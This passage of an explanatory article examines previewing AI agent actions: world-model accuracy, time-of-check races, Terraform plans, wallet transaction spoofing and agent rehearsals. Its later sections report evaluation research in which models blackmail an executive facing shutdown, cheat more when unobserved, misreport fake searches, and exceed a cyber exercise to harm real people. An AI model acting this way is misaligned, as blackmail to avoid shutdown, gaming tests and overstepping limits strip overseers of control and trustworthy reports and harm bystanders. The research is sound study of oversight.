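| Tool call | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Action on a web page | 80.0% | 85.2% |
| Action in a desktop program | 72.0% | 54.6% |

GPT-5.4 usually predicted when a command would fail, but it was right only about half the time when a terminal command depended on what had happened earlier. The tests included only actions with fairly predictable results, so they don't measure the error rate in ordinary work. The models tested date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

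Even a more capable model can't predict what will happen to something it has no information about. In a broader set of tests in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a language model grades the predictions and is instructed to accept any plausible contents for a folder that existed before the session began. This is fair for a realistic simulator used to train agents, but a preview has to be right about the actual folder. If Ana asked such a model what her rsync command would do, it might produce a convincing list of deleted photographs that left out the letters.

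Screens have the same problem, because they show only part of a program's state. Clicking "Paste" inserts whatever the user last copied, so the same click on two identical screens can have different results. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tests how far such hidden differences limit predictions, and how much a record of the agent's earlier actions helps.

### How errors build up

A preview of a whole task has to predict many steps, and each prediction starts from the one before. If a world model is right 95% of the time at each step, and errors are independent, the chance that it gets ten steps right is

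0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. After 20 steps it is 36%. To be right 95% of the time over ten steps, the model would need about 99.5% accuracy at each one.

Errors are unlikely to be independent. If a model wrongly predicts that a command will fail to create a folder, every later prediction describes a disk without that folder. But errors may also cluster in a few difficult tasks, leaving more of the others entirely correct, and some errors are harmless, such as predicting the wrong advertisement on a web page. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) warns that accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee reliability over longer sequences. *GUI-CC* (2026) tests this for screens by using each predicted screen as the starting point for the next prediction.

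Li and colleagues measured the effect in their text environments. Agents carried out whole tasks inside the trained world model, and the researchers then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment, so a ratio of 1 means that planning inside the world model worked as well as acting directly. The average ratio was 0.96 for household tasks but only 0.67 for the online shop, where the model had to generate search results.

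For one agent, GPT-4o, the shop ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1 when the simulation began with real search results. The obvious remedy is to read the real state again after every step and predict only the next one. But the preview then warns about a harmful step only when the agent has already reached it, perhaps with half the task done. SafePred's designers chose a compromise, which is to predict the next screen in some detail and the long-term effect only in general terms. (For robots, a later section describes one study's rule for deciding when to commit a previewed action.)

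### Can the model that made the mistake predict it?

An agent that misjudges an action may also mispredict its effects. Suppose an agent has wrongly learned that rsync's trailing slash means "this folder, by name". It will write Ana's mistaken command and, if asked what the command will do, predict a harmless copy for the same reason. The prediction then increases confidence in the command without adding any information. A prediction is more likely to help if the agent has learned the correct rule but failed to apply it, because the request might prompt it to do so. DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna had mixed results when they predicted the outcomes of their own plans, which suggests that both kinds of mistake occur.

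Agents can also fail to use a good forecast. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents are reluctant to consult a world model even when it would help, and that larger or more capable agents are more reluctant. When agents do consult one, they often consider only one possible future or override the forecast with their own overconfident reasoning.

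**A separate predictor** is the most practical response. SafePred used a different model from the agent's, but two models trained on similar text may make the same mistake about rsync. Training the predictor on the results of real actions is more promising. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that ordinary language training doesn't guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions, and that training on records of interaction can improve them.

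Li and colleagues tested such a predictor on an irreversible action, checking out in the online shop. Before checkout, the trained world model predicted whether the purchase would meet the customer's request. If it predicted a mismatch, the agent kept shopping. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 33.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. These gains are modest, and Claude's rate was only 62% when up to 50 checks were allowed. The researchers suggest that repeated checking led the agents into situations unlike those in the training records. The same problem could affect safety, because harmful actions are probably rare in such records and the predictor would have few examples to learn from.

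**Stated uncertainty** would let a reviewer give less weight to a doubtful forecast. SimAct could run each plan through 100 possible versions of the day and report that the user misses the appointment in 30 of them. An agent's own confidence can also be informative. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026), a test of agents on 14 unfamiliar Korean apps, the agent's confidence ranked possible actions better than any method that used predicted screens. But even if its ranking is good, an agent that reports 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time.

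**Abstaining** means that the predictor gives no forecast when its confidence is too low, and a person decides instead. This works only if low-confidence forecasts are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a predictor would be wrong about 50 actions in 1,000, and it abstains on the 100 with the lowest confidence. If 40 of the 50 errors are among those 100, only ten remain in the forecasts it gives. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 100 will contain only about five errors, and the person will have reviewed them for very little benefit.

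SafePred allows an action unless its world model predicts enough policy violations to exceed the risk limit, so a harmful effect that the model fails to predict adds nothing to the estimated risk. A more cautious version could ask the user about unfamiliar actions, much as Sentinel returns "clarify" when a fact needed to apply a rule is missing.

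## When the state or the action changes after the preview

Even a perfect forecast describes a system at only one moment, and the action runs later. In between, the state can change, which breaks the fresh condition, or a different action can replace the previewed one, which breaks the bound condition. The gap may last a few seconds, while an AI agent decides where to click, or several days, while a plan waits for approval.

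### Time of check to time of use

Ana's out-of-date backup preview, which cost her brother a passport scan, followed this timeline:

```
Ana:   12:00 preview ------------------------------> 14:00 real run
Disk:                    13:00 passport scan added
```

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, in which somebody checks a fact and acts on it after it has stopped being true. The problem is much older than AI agents. A program may, for example, check that a user has permission to edit a file and then open the file by name. If the name points to another file by then, the program writes to a file it never checked. The usual fix is to open the file once and do both the check and the write through that open file, so that both apply to the same file even if the name later points to another.

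A change in the state isn't always a problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the race for agents that use web browsers as

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

where s_c is the page when the agent checks it, s_u is the page when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) is the button or value that action a refers to on page s. If a clock in the corner advances, the page has changed, but "Buy" still buys the same ticket. If the ticket's price changes, the same click means something else.

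### A rule for running previewed actions

The remedy is a rule with two halves:

*Execute an action only if it is identical to the one in the preview and everything the preview read is unchanged.*

A program given the same command and inputs normally does the same thing, so the preview still describes what the program will do. Inputs that are easy to forget include the time of day and random numbers.

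Comparing version numbers is an easy way to check whether the state has changed since the preview. Suppose an online shop sells a mug for $20, and a program previews a discount that would lower the price to $18. The database stores a version number with the price, currently 7, and adds one at every change. If a colleague raises the price to $30 before the discount runs, the version becomes 8, and the mismatch shows that the preview is out of date.

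The program can't safely check the version and then write the price in separate steps, because the colleague might act between them. A conditional write combines the two in one request: "set the price to $18 if the version is still 7". The database then checks the version and writes the price in a single atomic operation, meaning that nothing can interrupt it.

A lock prevents the change instead of detecting it. The program locks the price before making the preview, and anyone else who wants to change it must wait until the discount has run. That wait is fine if it lasts a tenth of a second, but not if a reviewer is away for an hour. Conditional writes therefore suit human review better, although each rejected write needs a new preview.

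All these checks detect changes only in the state they record. Suppose the preview also used the supplier's charge of $15 to show a profit of $3 per mug. If the supplier then raises the charge to $19, the shop's price is still at version 7, so the discount goes through at a loss of $1 per mug. Recording the version of the whole database would catch this if the charge is stored there, but then a new customer review of a teapot would also invalidate the preview.

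### What a saved Terraform plan fixes

A Terraform user can save a plan to a file with `terraform plan -out=tfplan` and apply it later with `terraform apply tfplan`. According to HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation*, the file holds a full copy of the configuration, the state the plan applies to, and the variables the user supplied. If somebody edits the configuration after the review, the saved plan still makes the reviewed changes. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* adds that the user can't pass planning options with the file, and that Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation because it treats the file as the approval. Terraform stops with an error if somebody has upgraded it or one of its plugins since the planning step.

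The plan file doesn't fix everything the real run depends on. It can refer to modules and data files by their location on disk, so HashiCorp advises teams to archive the whole working directory and unpack it at the same path before applying the plan. The bug report *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes* describes a case where a template changed after the plan and Terraform's check on planned values stopped the run. Credentials are a more serious problem. Terraform can't check whether the credentials for the real run lead to the same cloud account as those for the plan, so a team that uses two sets has to check this itself.

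A team can also approve one plan and run another. If two saved plans are waiting, the approval has to specify which file it covers. HashiCorp recommends keeping only one plan outstanding at a time.

### When Terraform rejects a plan, and what it misses

Terraform's state has a version number, called the serial, and an identifier, called the lineage, that stays the same across versions of that state. The plan file stores both, according to a reply to kansberry in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. Before applying the plan, Terraform compares them with the values in the latest state. If the serial differs, Terraform does not apply the plan and reports that it is stale.

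Carrying out one plan therefore invalidates any others made from the same state, unless the run changed nothing. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, discards the outdated plans automatically, according to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*. The check can also reject plans that are still correct. *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another forum thread, notes that this can happen after a command edits Terraform's record without touching any live object. In Kansberry's case, Terraform reported a plan as stale after a run with no changes, although such runs seemed to leave both fields as they were.

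The larger weakness is that the serial belongs to Terraform's record and not to the live system. Someone who changes a server through the cloud service's website doesn't change the serial. Terraform also skips its usual refresh when it applies a saved plan, so it doesn't look for the drift. The result depends on what the outside change touched:

| Change made outside Terraform after the plan | What the saved plan does |
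|---|---|
| Someone resizes a server that the plan also resizes | Overwrites the new size |
| Someone alters a setting that the plan doesn't touch | Leaves the alteration in place |
| Someone deletes a storage bucket that the plan needs | Fails partway through |

The post *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021) demonstrates the first case. Its author saved a plan to enlarge a server from `t2.micro` to `t2.medium`, manually changed the server to `t2.small`, and then applied the plan. Terraform made the server a `t2.medium` without reporting the manual change. That did no harm, but if the author had manually changed the server to a much larger size, applying the approved plan would have shrunk it.

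The deleted bucket comes from HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration*, a tutorial in which readers save a plan to add a file to a bucket, delete the bucket by hand, and then apply the plan. The cloud service rejects the file and Terraform reports the error. A larger plan could leave the system half changed, but the user at least finds out about the failure, unlike when a size is overwritten.

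Running `terraform apply` without a saved plan has the opposite weakness. Terraform refreshes its record, makes a new plan, and prompts the user to approve it. This plan is fresher, but it may differ from one that colleagues reviewed yesterday. When a user makes a plan without saving it, Terraform prints a warning that it "can't guarantee to take exactly these actions" later (HashiCorp, *Manage resource drift*). With the option `-auto-approve`, nobody reads the new plan before Terraform applies it.

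Terraform locks its state while it waits for the user's approval and applies the changes. The lock stops a second Terraform run from interfering, but it doesn't stop someone from changing resources through the cloud service's website.

A team can get most of both benefits by making a new plan just before applying the saved one and comparing the two. If they match, the team can apply the exact plan that was approved, and the gap between the last check and the apply shrinks from days to minutes. The result can still vary. Replying to raqsebismil in *Terraform Plan Auto Apply Risks*, a forum user points out that Terraform makes independent changes at the same time, so they may reach the cloud service in either order. If the configuration omits a dependency between two objects, the same plan may succeed one time and fail the next.

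### Committing exactly what was previewed

A robot-planning system from November 2026 builds the bound condition into its commit command. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse Intent, Fine Physics*, gave the model GPT-6 Astra a simulated task, which was to push a T-shaped block into a given position. The work proceeds in rounds:

1. The agent looks at the current image and writes five movement commands to a file.
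2. It asks for a preview. A world model predicts the motion and returns five images, which show where marked points on the block would go. They also show the outcomes of 99 slightly altered versions of the commands.
3. The agent edits the file and previews again, up to 20 times, or commits.
4. On commit, the system runs the commands exactly as they stood at the latest preview.
5. The agent receives images of the real result and starts another round.

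A commit runs the commands from the last preview, so any later edit to the file is ignored unless the agent requests another preview before committing. The agent might not expect this, but it prevents the agent from running commands whose predicted effects it hasn't seen.

With previews, the agent solved 16 of 21 tasks in one deployment, up from 10 without them, and 21 in another, up from 12. The study didn't test a version in which late edits took effect, so these gains show that the forecasts were useful but don't show whether the commit rule was. At the last predicted step, the forecasts had a median error of about 5 pixels, for points that were predicted to move 18 to 20 pixels on average. Only the pusher moves the block in this simulation, so the preview can't become outdated while the agent thinks, as it could in a kitchen where somebody might pick up the cup.

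Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AOSPEC*, apply both halves of the rule, though their aim is speed. Like TomasuLLM, from the section on copies, AOSpec guesses an agent's coming commands and runs them early in isolation, concentrating on the slow ones. When the agent issues its real command, AOSpec uses the early result only if

guessed action = requested action, and version at the start of the early run = version now

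The actions match only if the tool and all its arguments are the same. The version is a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file system's contents, so comparing two versions takes one step however many files there are. If the actions or the versions differ, AOSpec discards the early result and runs the requested command normally. In replays of recorded agent runs, running commands early reduced total time by 11.8% to 32.5% on average, with larger savings for models that write faster.

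Hashing everything is simple and strict. If the agent corrects a spelling mistake in a README file, AOSpec discards a test run that started earlier, even if the tests never read the README. TomasuLLM avoids some of this waste by checking only the files that a command read. False rejections are tolerable in AOSpec because they waste only some computing time, whereas a team that hashed its whole system would have to repeat a human review after every trivial change. AOSpec also excludes inputs and effects outside the file system, which the hash can't cover. For example, a command that checks a flight price could find a different price a minute later even if no file had changed.

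### Two studies of the race in AI agents

AI agents are prone to this race because they spend time reasoning between checking the state and acting on it. Researchers have paid it little attention. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) classified 39 papers and put only two in the category for time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU).

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied agents that call software tools. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, takes 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls each from an existing collection covering banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. In the correct sequence of calls for 56 of these tasks, they found an early call that reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call that assumes it hasn't changed. A change between the two calls could cause an error in these tasks, but nobody made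 such a change during the test.

The researchers tried three defences on an agent that ran on GPT-4o:

- A language model rewrote the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- A monitor watched for risky pairs of tool calls and halted the agent when it saw one. GPT-4o had chosen the pairs from the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those that the agent produced.
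- A "tool fuser" joined a risky pair of calls into one. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or by about three tasks out of 66. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the plans were vulnerable. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight out of 66 is 12%. If so, both figures omit most of the vulnerable runs.

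The clearest gain is the shorter gap between the two calls, which fell by about 95% in the combined test. But a fused tool saves that time by leaving out the model's reasoning between the calls. If the agent was supposed to read the calendar and then decide whether to book a meeting, fusing the calls removes the decision. A tool that booked the meeting only if the slot was still free would keep the decision and close the gap completely.

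Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on web pages that change while the agent is computing its next action. They used the nine purpose-built pages of their benchmark, DynWeb, and five real websites. Each case has a simple instruction and a clear test of failure. In one, the instruction is "buy if the price is at most $600", and the price on the page rises from $500 to $700.

| What changes | Cases | Example | Agents that failed |
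|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 5 | A pop-up covers the link to an article | 7 of 10 |
| Data | 7 | A ticket's price rises above the user's limit | 10 of 10 |
| Time limit | 2 | A one-time password expires | 10 of 10 |

Each agent failed either all the cases in a category or none. The three that handled layout changes select a button by its identity in the page's code, much as a careful program keeps using a file it has already opened. If the button disappears, the click fails. The other seven click at a position on the screen and hit whatever is there. Selecting a button by its identity doesn't protect against a price change, because the button stays the same.

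These rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary browsing. The researchers timed the changes on the nine constructed pages to fall within the agent's thinking time, and they chose the real sites because their pages change. The timing is still plausible, since an agent may spend 5 to 15 seconds on one step, and many pages load an advertisement within that time.

The defence is a version check for web pages. While the agent is choosing an action, the browser records changes to the page's text, structure and layout. Just before the agent acts, a program checks the record. If it is empty, the action goes ahead; otherwise the program cancels it and alerts the user. The group added this check to OpenAI's sample agent, which had failed in all 14 cases, and ran each case ten times without a failure. Warning the agent in its instructions that pages may change made no measurable difference.

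The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It cut the gap between the last observation and the click from about ten seconds to about 0.13 seconds, which Jiang and colleagues argue would be hard for an attacker to hit. The check is designed to ignore cosmetic changes such as a new background colour, but a refreshed advertisement can still trigger a false alarm and stop the agent. The protected agent's zero failures in this test don't show how much useful work it could do, because an agent that stopped at every step would have scored the same.

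The check also covers only the page. If a shop raises a price on its server and the page still shows the old one, the record stays empty and the agent buys at the new price. Jiang and colleagues propose a browser feature that would accept an action together with a precondition and carry it out only if the precondition held. Like a conditional write, this would close the remaining 0.13-second gap. It would not catch the outdated price, though, unless the shop's server accepted the condition.

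### Wallet previews and a changed ledger

Attackers try to break both conditions in cryptocurrency wallets for profit. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program stored on it. To make a payment or use a contract, a wallet's owner signs a transaction with a secret key. The network runs the transaction in a block with others, and nobody can cancel it afterwards. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) therefore calls previews and simulations "the last defensive layer before irrevocable execution".

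In a transaction simulation, the wallet or a service it contacts runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the ledger's current state. It then shows the owner what would enter and leave the wallet. The real transaction runs later, on whatever state the ledger has by then.

ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing*, a report by a company that sells protection against such fraud, describes a victim who lost 143.45 ether, worth about $460,895. A fraudulent website offered a small payment, and the simulation showed a tiny amount of ether coming in. The fraudsters then changed the contract's state so that the same transaction would empty the wallet, and the victim signed it about 30 seconds later. The signed transaction was exactly the one in the preview, so the bound condition held and only freshness failed.

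Simulating again at the moment of signing would have shown the loss in this case, because the change had happened 30 seconds earlier. ScamSniffer recommends this, along with a visible timestamp on every simulation and a warning when the simulation is too old. But even the most recent simulation can't account for a transaction that the network will run just before the owner's. *WalletProbe* (2025) examined ten wallet extensions that offered simulation and found all ten vulnerable to this, because each simulates one transaction by itself.

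*TxT* (2023) proposes running the transaction on the current state of the Ethereum blockchain, then having the user check whether other incoming transactions have changed the contracts involved. If they have, the preview is no longer valid. The contracts could still change between this check and the real run. A wallet that is itself a smart contract could close this gap by attaching a condition to the transaction, such as "cancel everything if my balance falls by more than $10". The network would test the condition as part of running the transaction, as a database does with a conditional write.

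Some simulations are wrong from the start, and refreshing the preview wouldn't help. Persson (2024), in *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, warns that a contract may behave differently in a simulation and that random numbers can change the outcome. An attacker may also have taken control of the simulation service. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* proposes that wallets demand mathematical proof of the ledger data behind a simulation, so they don't have to trust the service.

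### Bybit: a different transaction from the one on the screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest such theft up to that time. The money was in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction. According to *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026), the attackers had broken into a developer's computer at the company that provided the wallet software and altered the code of the wallet's signing page. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled. *RiskTagger* (2025) notes that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

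The bound condition failed because the screen described one action and the signatures authorised another. Fresh state would have made no difference, since the failure didn't depend on the ledger changing between the preview and the signature. The cryptography was intact, but it protected the wrong transaction. Requiring several signers didn't help because they relied on the same compromised page.

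*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) notes that experts had audited the wallet's contract but not the interface on which people approved transactions. It classes the theft as targeted phishing of the signers, which places more blame on them than the explanation that the signing page was altered. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) attributes the theft to weak checks on outside suppliers, a lack of monitoring, and too few independent ways for signers to verify a transaction.

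An independent check has to start from the exact data the signer is about to sign. A separate signing device can do this if it translates the data into a readable description itself. If it only displays an unreadable code, the signer still has to rely on the web page for the meaning. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) identifies this opacity as a reason people unknowingly approve harmful transactions.

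*Intent-Bound Authorization* proposes that several independent signers each decode the data and tie the approval to the effects they find. Each approval would work only once, and an operation that replaces the wallet's program would have to go through a separate procedure, so it couldn't pass as a transfer. European payment rules already contain a simpler version, called dynamic linking. The code a customer uses to approve an online payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and becomes invalid if either changes.

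The data in the fraudulent website's transaction never changed, so decoding it would not have protected the victim. When a contract's behaviour depends on the ledger, the approval must also include a condition on the result.

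## Rehearsing an agent instead of previewing its action

A signer can check a transaction only once it exists, but people often want to approve an AI agent before it has chosen any action. They watch it do the task in a test environment and, if all goes well, let it do the task on the real system. Although this rehearsal resembles a preview, it doesn't show the actions that will run, because the agent chooses its actions again when it does the task for real.

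Suppose Ana hands her monthly backup to an agent. On a spare copy of the disk, the agent runs `rsync -a photos /backup/`, which copies the folder and deletes nothing. Ana then gives the agent the same request on the real disk, but it adds `--delete` and a slash after `photos`, and rsync deletes the letters. The spare copy was accurate and the real disk hadn't changed, but the bound condition failed because the command that ran wasn't the one Ana had seen. The rehearsal showed her only one sample of the agent's behaviour. It would have served as a preview if she had run the rehearsed command herself.

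### Why the same agent types different commands

A language model writes a few letters at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible continuation, and the software running it usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 on 19 office tasks, ten times each, with identical instructions and the usual temperature of 1. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. Yagubyan compared the runs in pairs, on two scales from 0 to 1:

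- **Sequence of tools.** Two runs of four calls that differ in one call score 0.75. The average was 0.87.
- **Arguments**, the details that the agent passes to a tool, such as a date or a recipient. The score is the share of details that two runs have in common. The average was 0.69, and for vague requests it was only 0.52.

Yagubyan considers the variation in arguments benign because it didn't predict whether an agent completed its task. Many of the differences were only in wording. This finding is less reassuring for dangerous commands, because their arguments often cause the harm. Ana's agent used the same tool both times, and what happened to the letters depended on one option and one slash.

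Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice but not all the variation. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server may change the order depending on how many other requests it is handling. If two continuations are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. When *MemCode* (2026), a paper on agents' memory, repeated a test of 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero, the best run answered 13 more questions correctly than the worst.

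Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found larger differences in longer tasks. They tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed it in some runs, and newer models weren't reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do the same job. The agents chose similar kinds of actions in each run but varied the order, which can matter a great deal. For example, an agent that makes a new backup before deleting the old one is fairly safe, but if it deletes first and the copying fails, no backup is left.

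### What 100 clean rehearsals show

More rehearsals give a better picture of an agent's behaviour, but rare harm is hard to rule out. Suppose an agent does harm in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that 100 runs in a row are all harmless is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If the failure rate p is 3%, the probability of 100 clean rehearsals is 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, 100 clean rehearsals rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate this limit for n clean runs: the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

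| Clean rehearsals | Highest rate of harm not ruled out | Harmful runs in 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But someone who plans to run an agent 10,000 times and can tolerate three harmful runs would need about 10,000 clean rehearsals first.

A few rehearsals can miss even common harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. If each run carried that risk, someone who watched only five would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing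 wrong. The incident also shows that a rehearsal can cause harm if the test environment is connected to the outside world.

The rule of three holds only if real runs resemble the rehearsals. If an agent behaves differently in tests, even a million clean rehearsals may be no evidence of how it will behave in real runs.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Software without any AI can also behave differently when it detects a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

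Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Repeating the official test would have produced more passes. A dry-run flag also gives a program one path for tests and another for real work, but the two usually diverge by accident, whereas somebody at Volkswagen wrote the difference deliberately. An AI model could acquire such a difference without anyone intending it, if it learned during training to recognise tests and behave differently in them.

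### Mentioning a test and acting differently

There are signs that this is happening. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute also found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether they are monitored.

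Many published figures, however, measure only how often a model *mentions* that it may be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants with opportunities to sabotage safety research. When the models could reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Neither model sabotaged anything. Forkast reports a similar fall between OpenAI models, from 43% of samples for an early version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

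A lower figure sounds like good news, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured both for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They counted how often the model's own reasoning mentioned a test of its conduct, then gave the transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test:

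| Source of the transcript | Mentioned a test of its conduct | Classified as a test when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 0.018% | 5.38% |
| Tests for scheming | 26.80% | 99.99% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 1.20% | 100% |
| A public programming test | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows what the model can recognise when asked. It doesn't show that the model recognised it during the task, or that doing so affected what it did.

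Evidence that the belief changes *behaviour* goes back at least to Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one of its fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 ran a company's e-mail and could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. When asked to consider first whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it decided it was being tested. These figures don't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the model sorted the runs itself and may have judged the less tempting ones to be tests.

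Experiments that change whether a model believes it is being tested give better evidence. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the testing company Apollo Research, reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being in a test, and less when they added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The result is very tentative, according to peralice, who did the work in a couple of days and chose the sentence because it seemed the most telling.

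Two OpenAI studies suggest that an agent does not always behave better when it knows it is being tested. During part of o3's training, mentions of being in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% in tests of the model's conduct, but in many of these tests, actions against the developers' wishes stayed about as common or became more so. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, the opposite of the Volkswagen pattern. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, for better if the description was correct and for worse if it was wrong. This may explain why peralice's sentence, which said that the benchmark measured behaviour, had such an effect on Fable 5.2.

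A rehearsal can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is, and developers don't always report which. Anthropic examined the internal signals of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, during simulated conversations. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model's belief that it was being tested had affected a choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company doesn't say whether this belief made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also recognize tests.

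A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so the mistaken belief can't fully explain its behaviour. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. When UK AISI tested two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute couldn't rule out that they behaved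 well because they recognised the test.

### More realistic rehearsals

One remedy is to make the test harder to tell apart from real work. Souly and colleagues built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and ran ordinary programming tasks in it. They showed models one of these transcripts beside a real one and asked which came from a test. Most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

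The models still picked out the sabotage scenarios because the task itself looked suspicious. This may be unavoidable in a rehearsal for rare, high-stakes situations. It matters less if the agent will meet the same kind of task in real work, where it would probably look just as suspicious.

Williams and colleagues took real conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones.

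The group used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after its release. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the forecast was within a factor of about five. But "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 1.7. Differences between the simulation and the real product seem to have been the main cause. At the true rate, 100 rehearsals would have had only about a 3.5% chance of showing this behaviour even once.

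Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because each command needs a reply from the system it acts on. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the rehearsal is meant to reveal. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the replies, with help from the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and read-only access to outside services. When a third model was asked which of two sessions was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. However, a reply that looks real can still be wrong about a particular disk, a weakness that world models share.

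### Committing the rehearsed result

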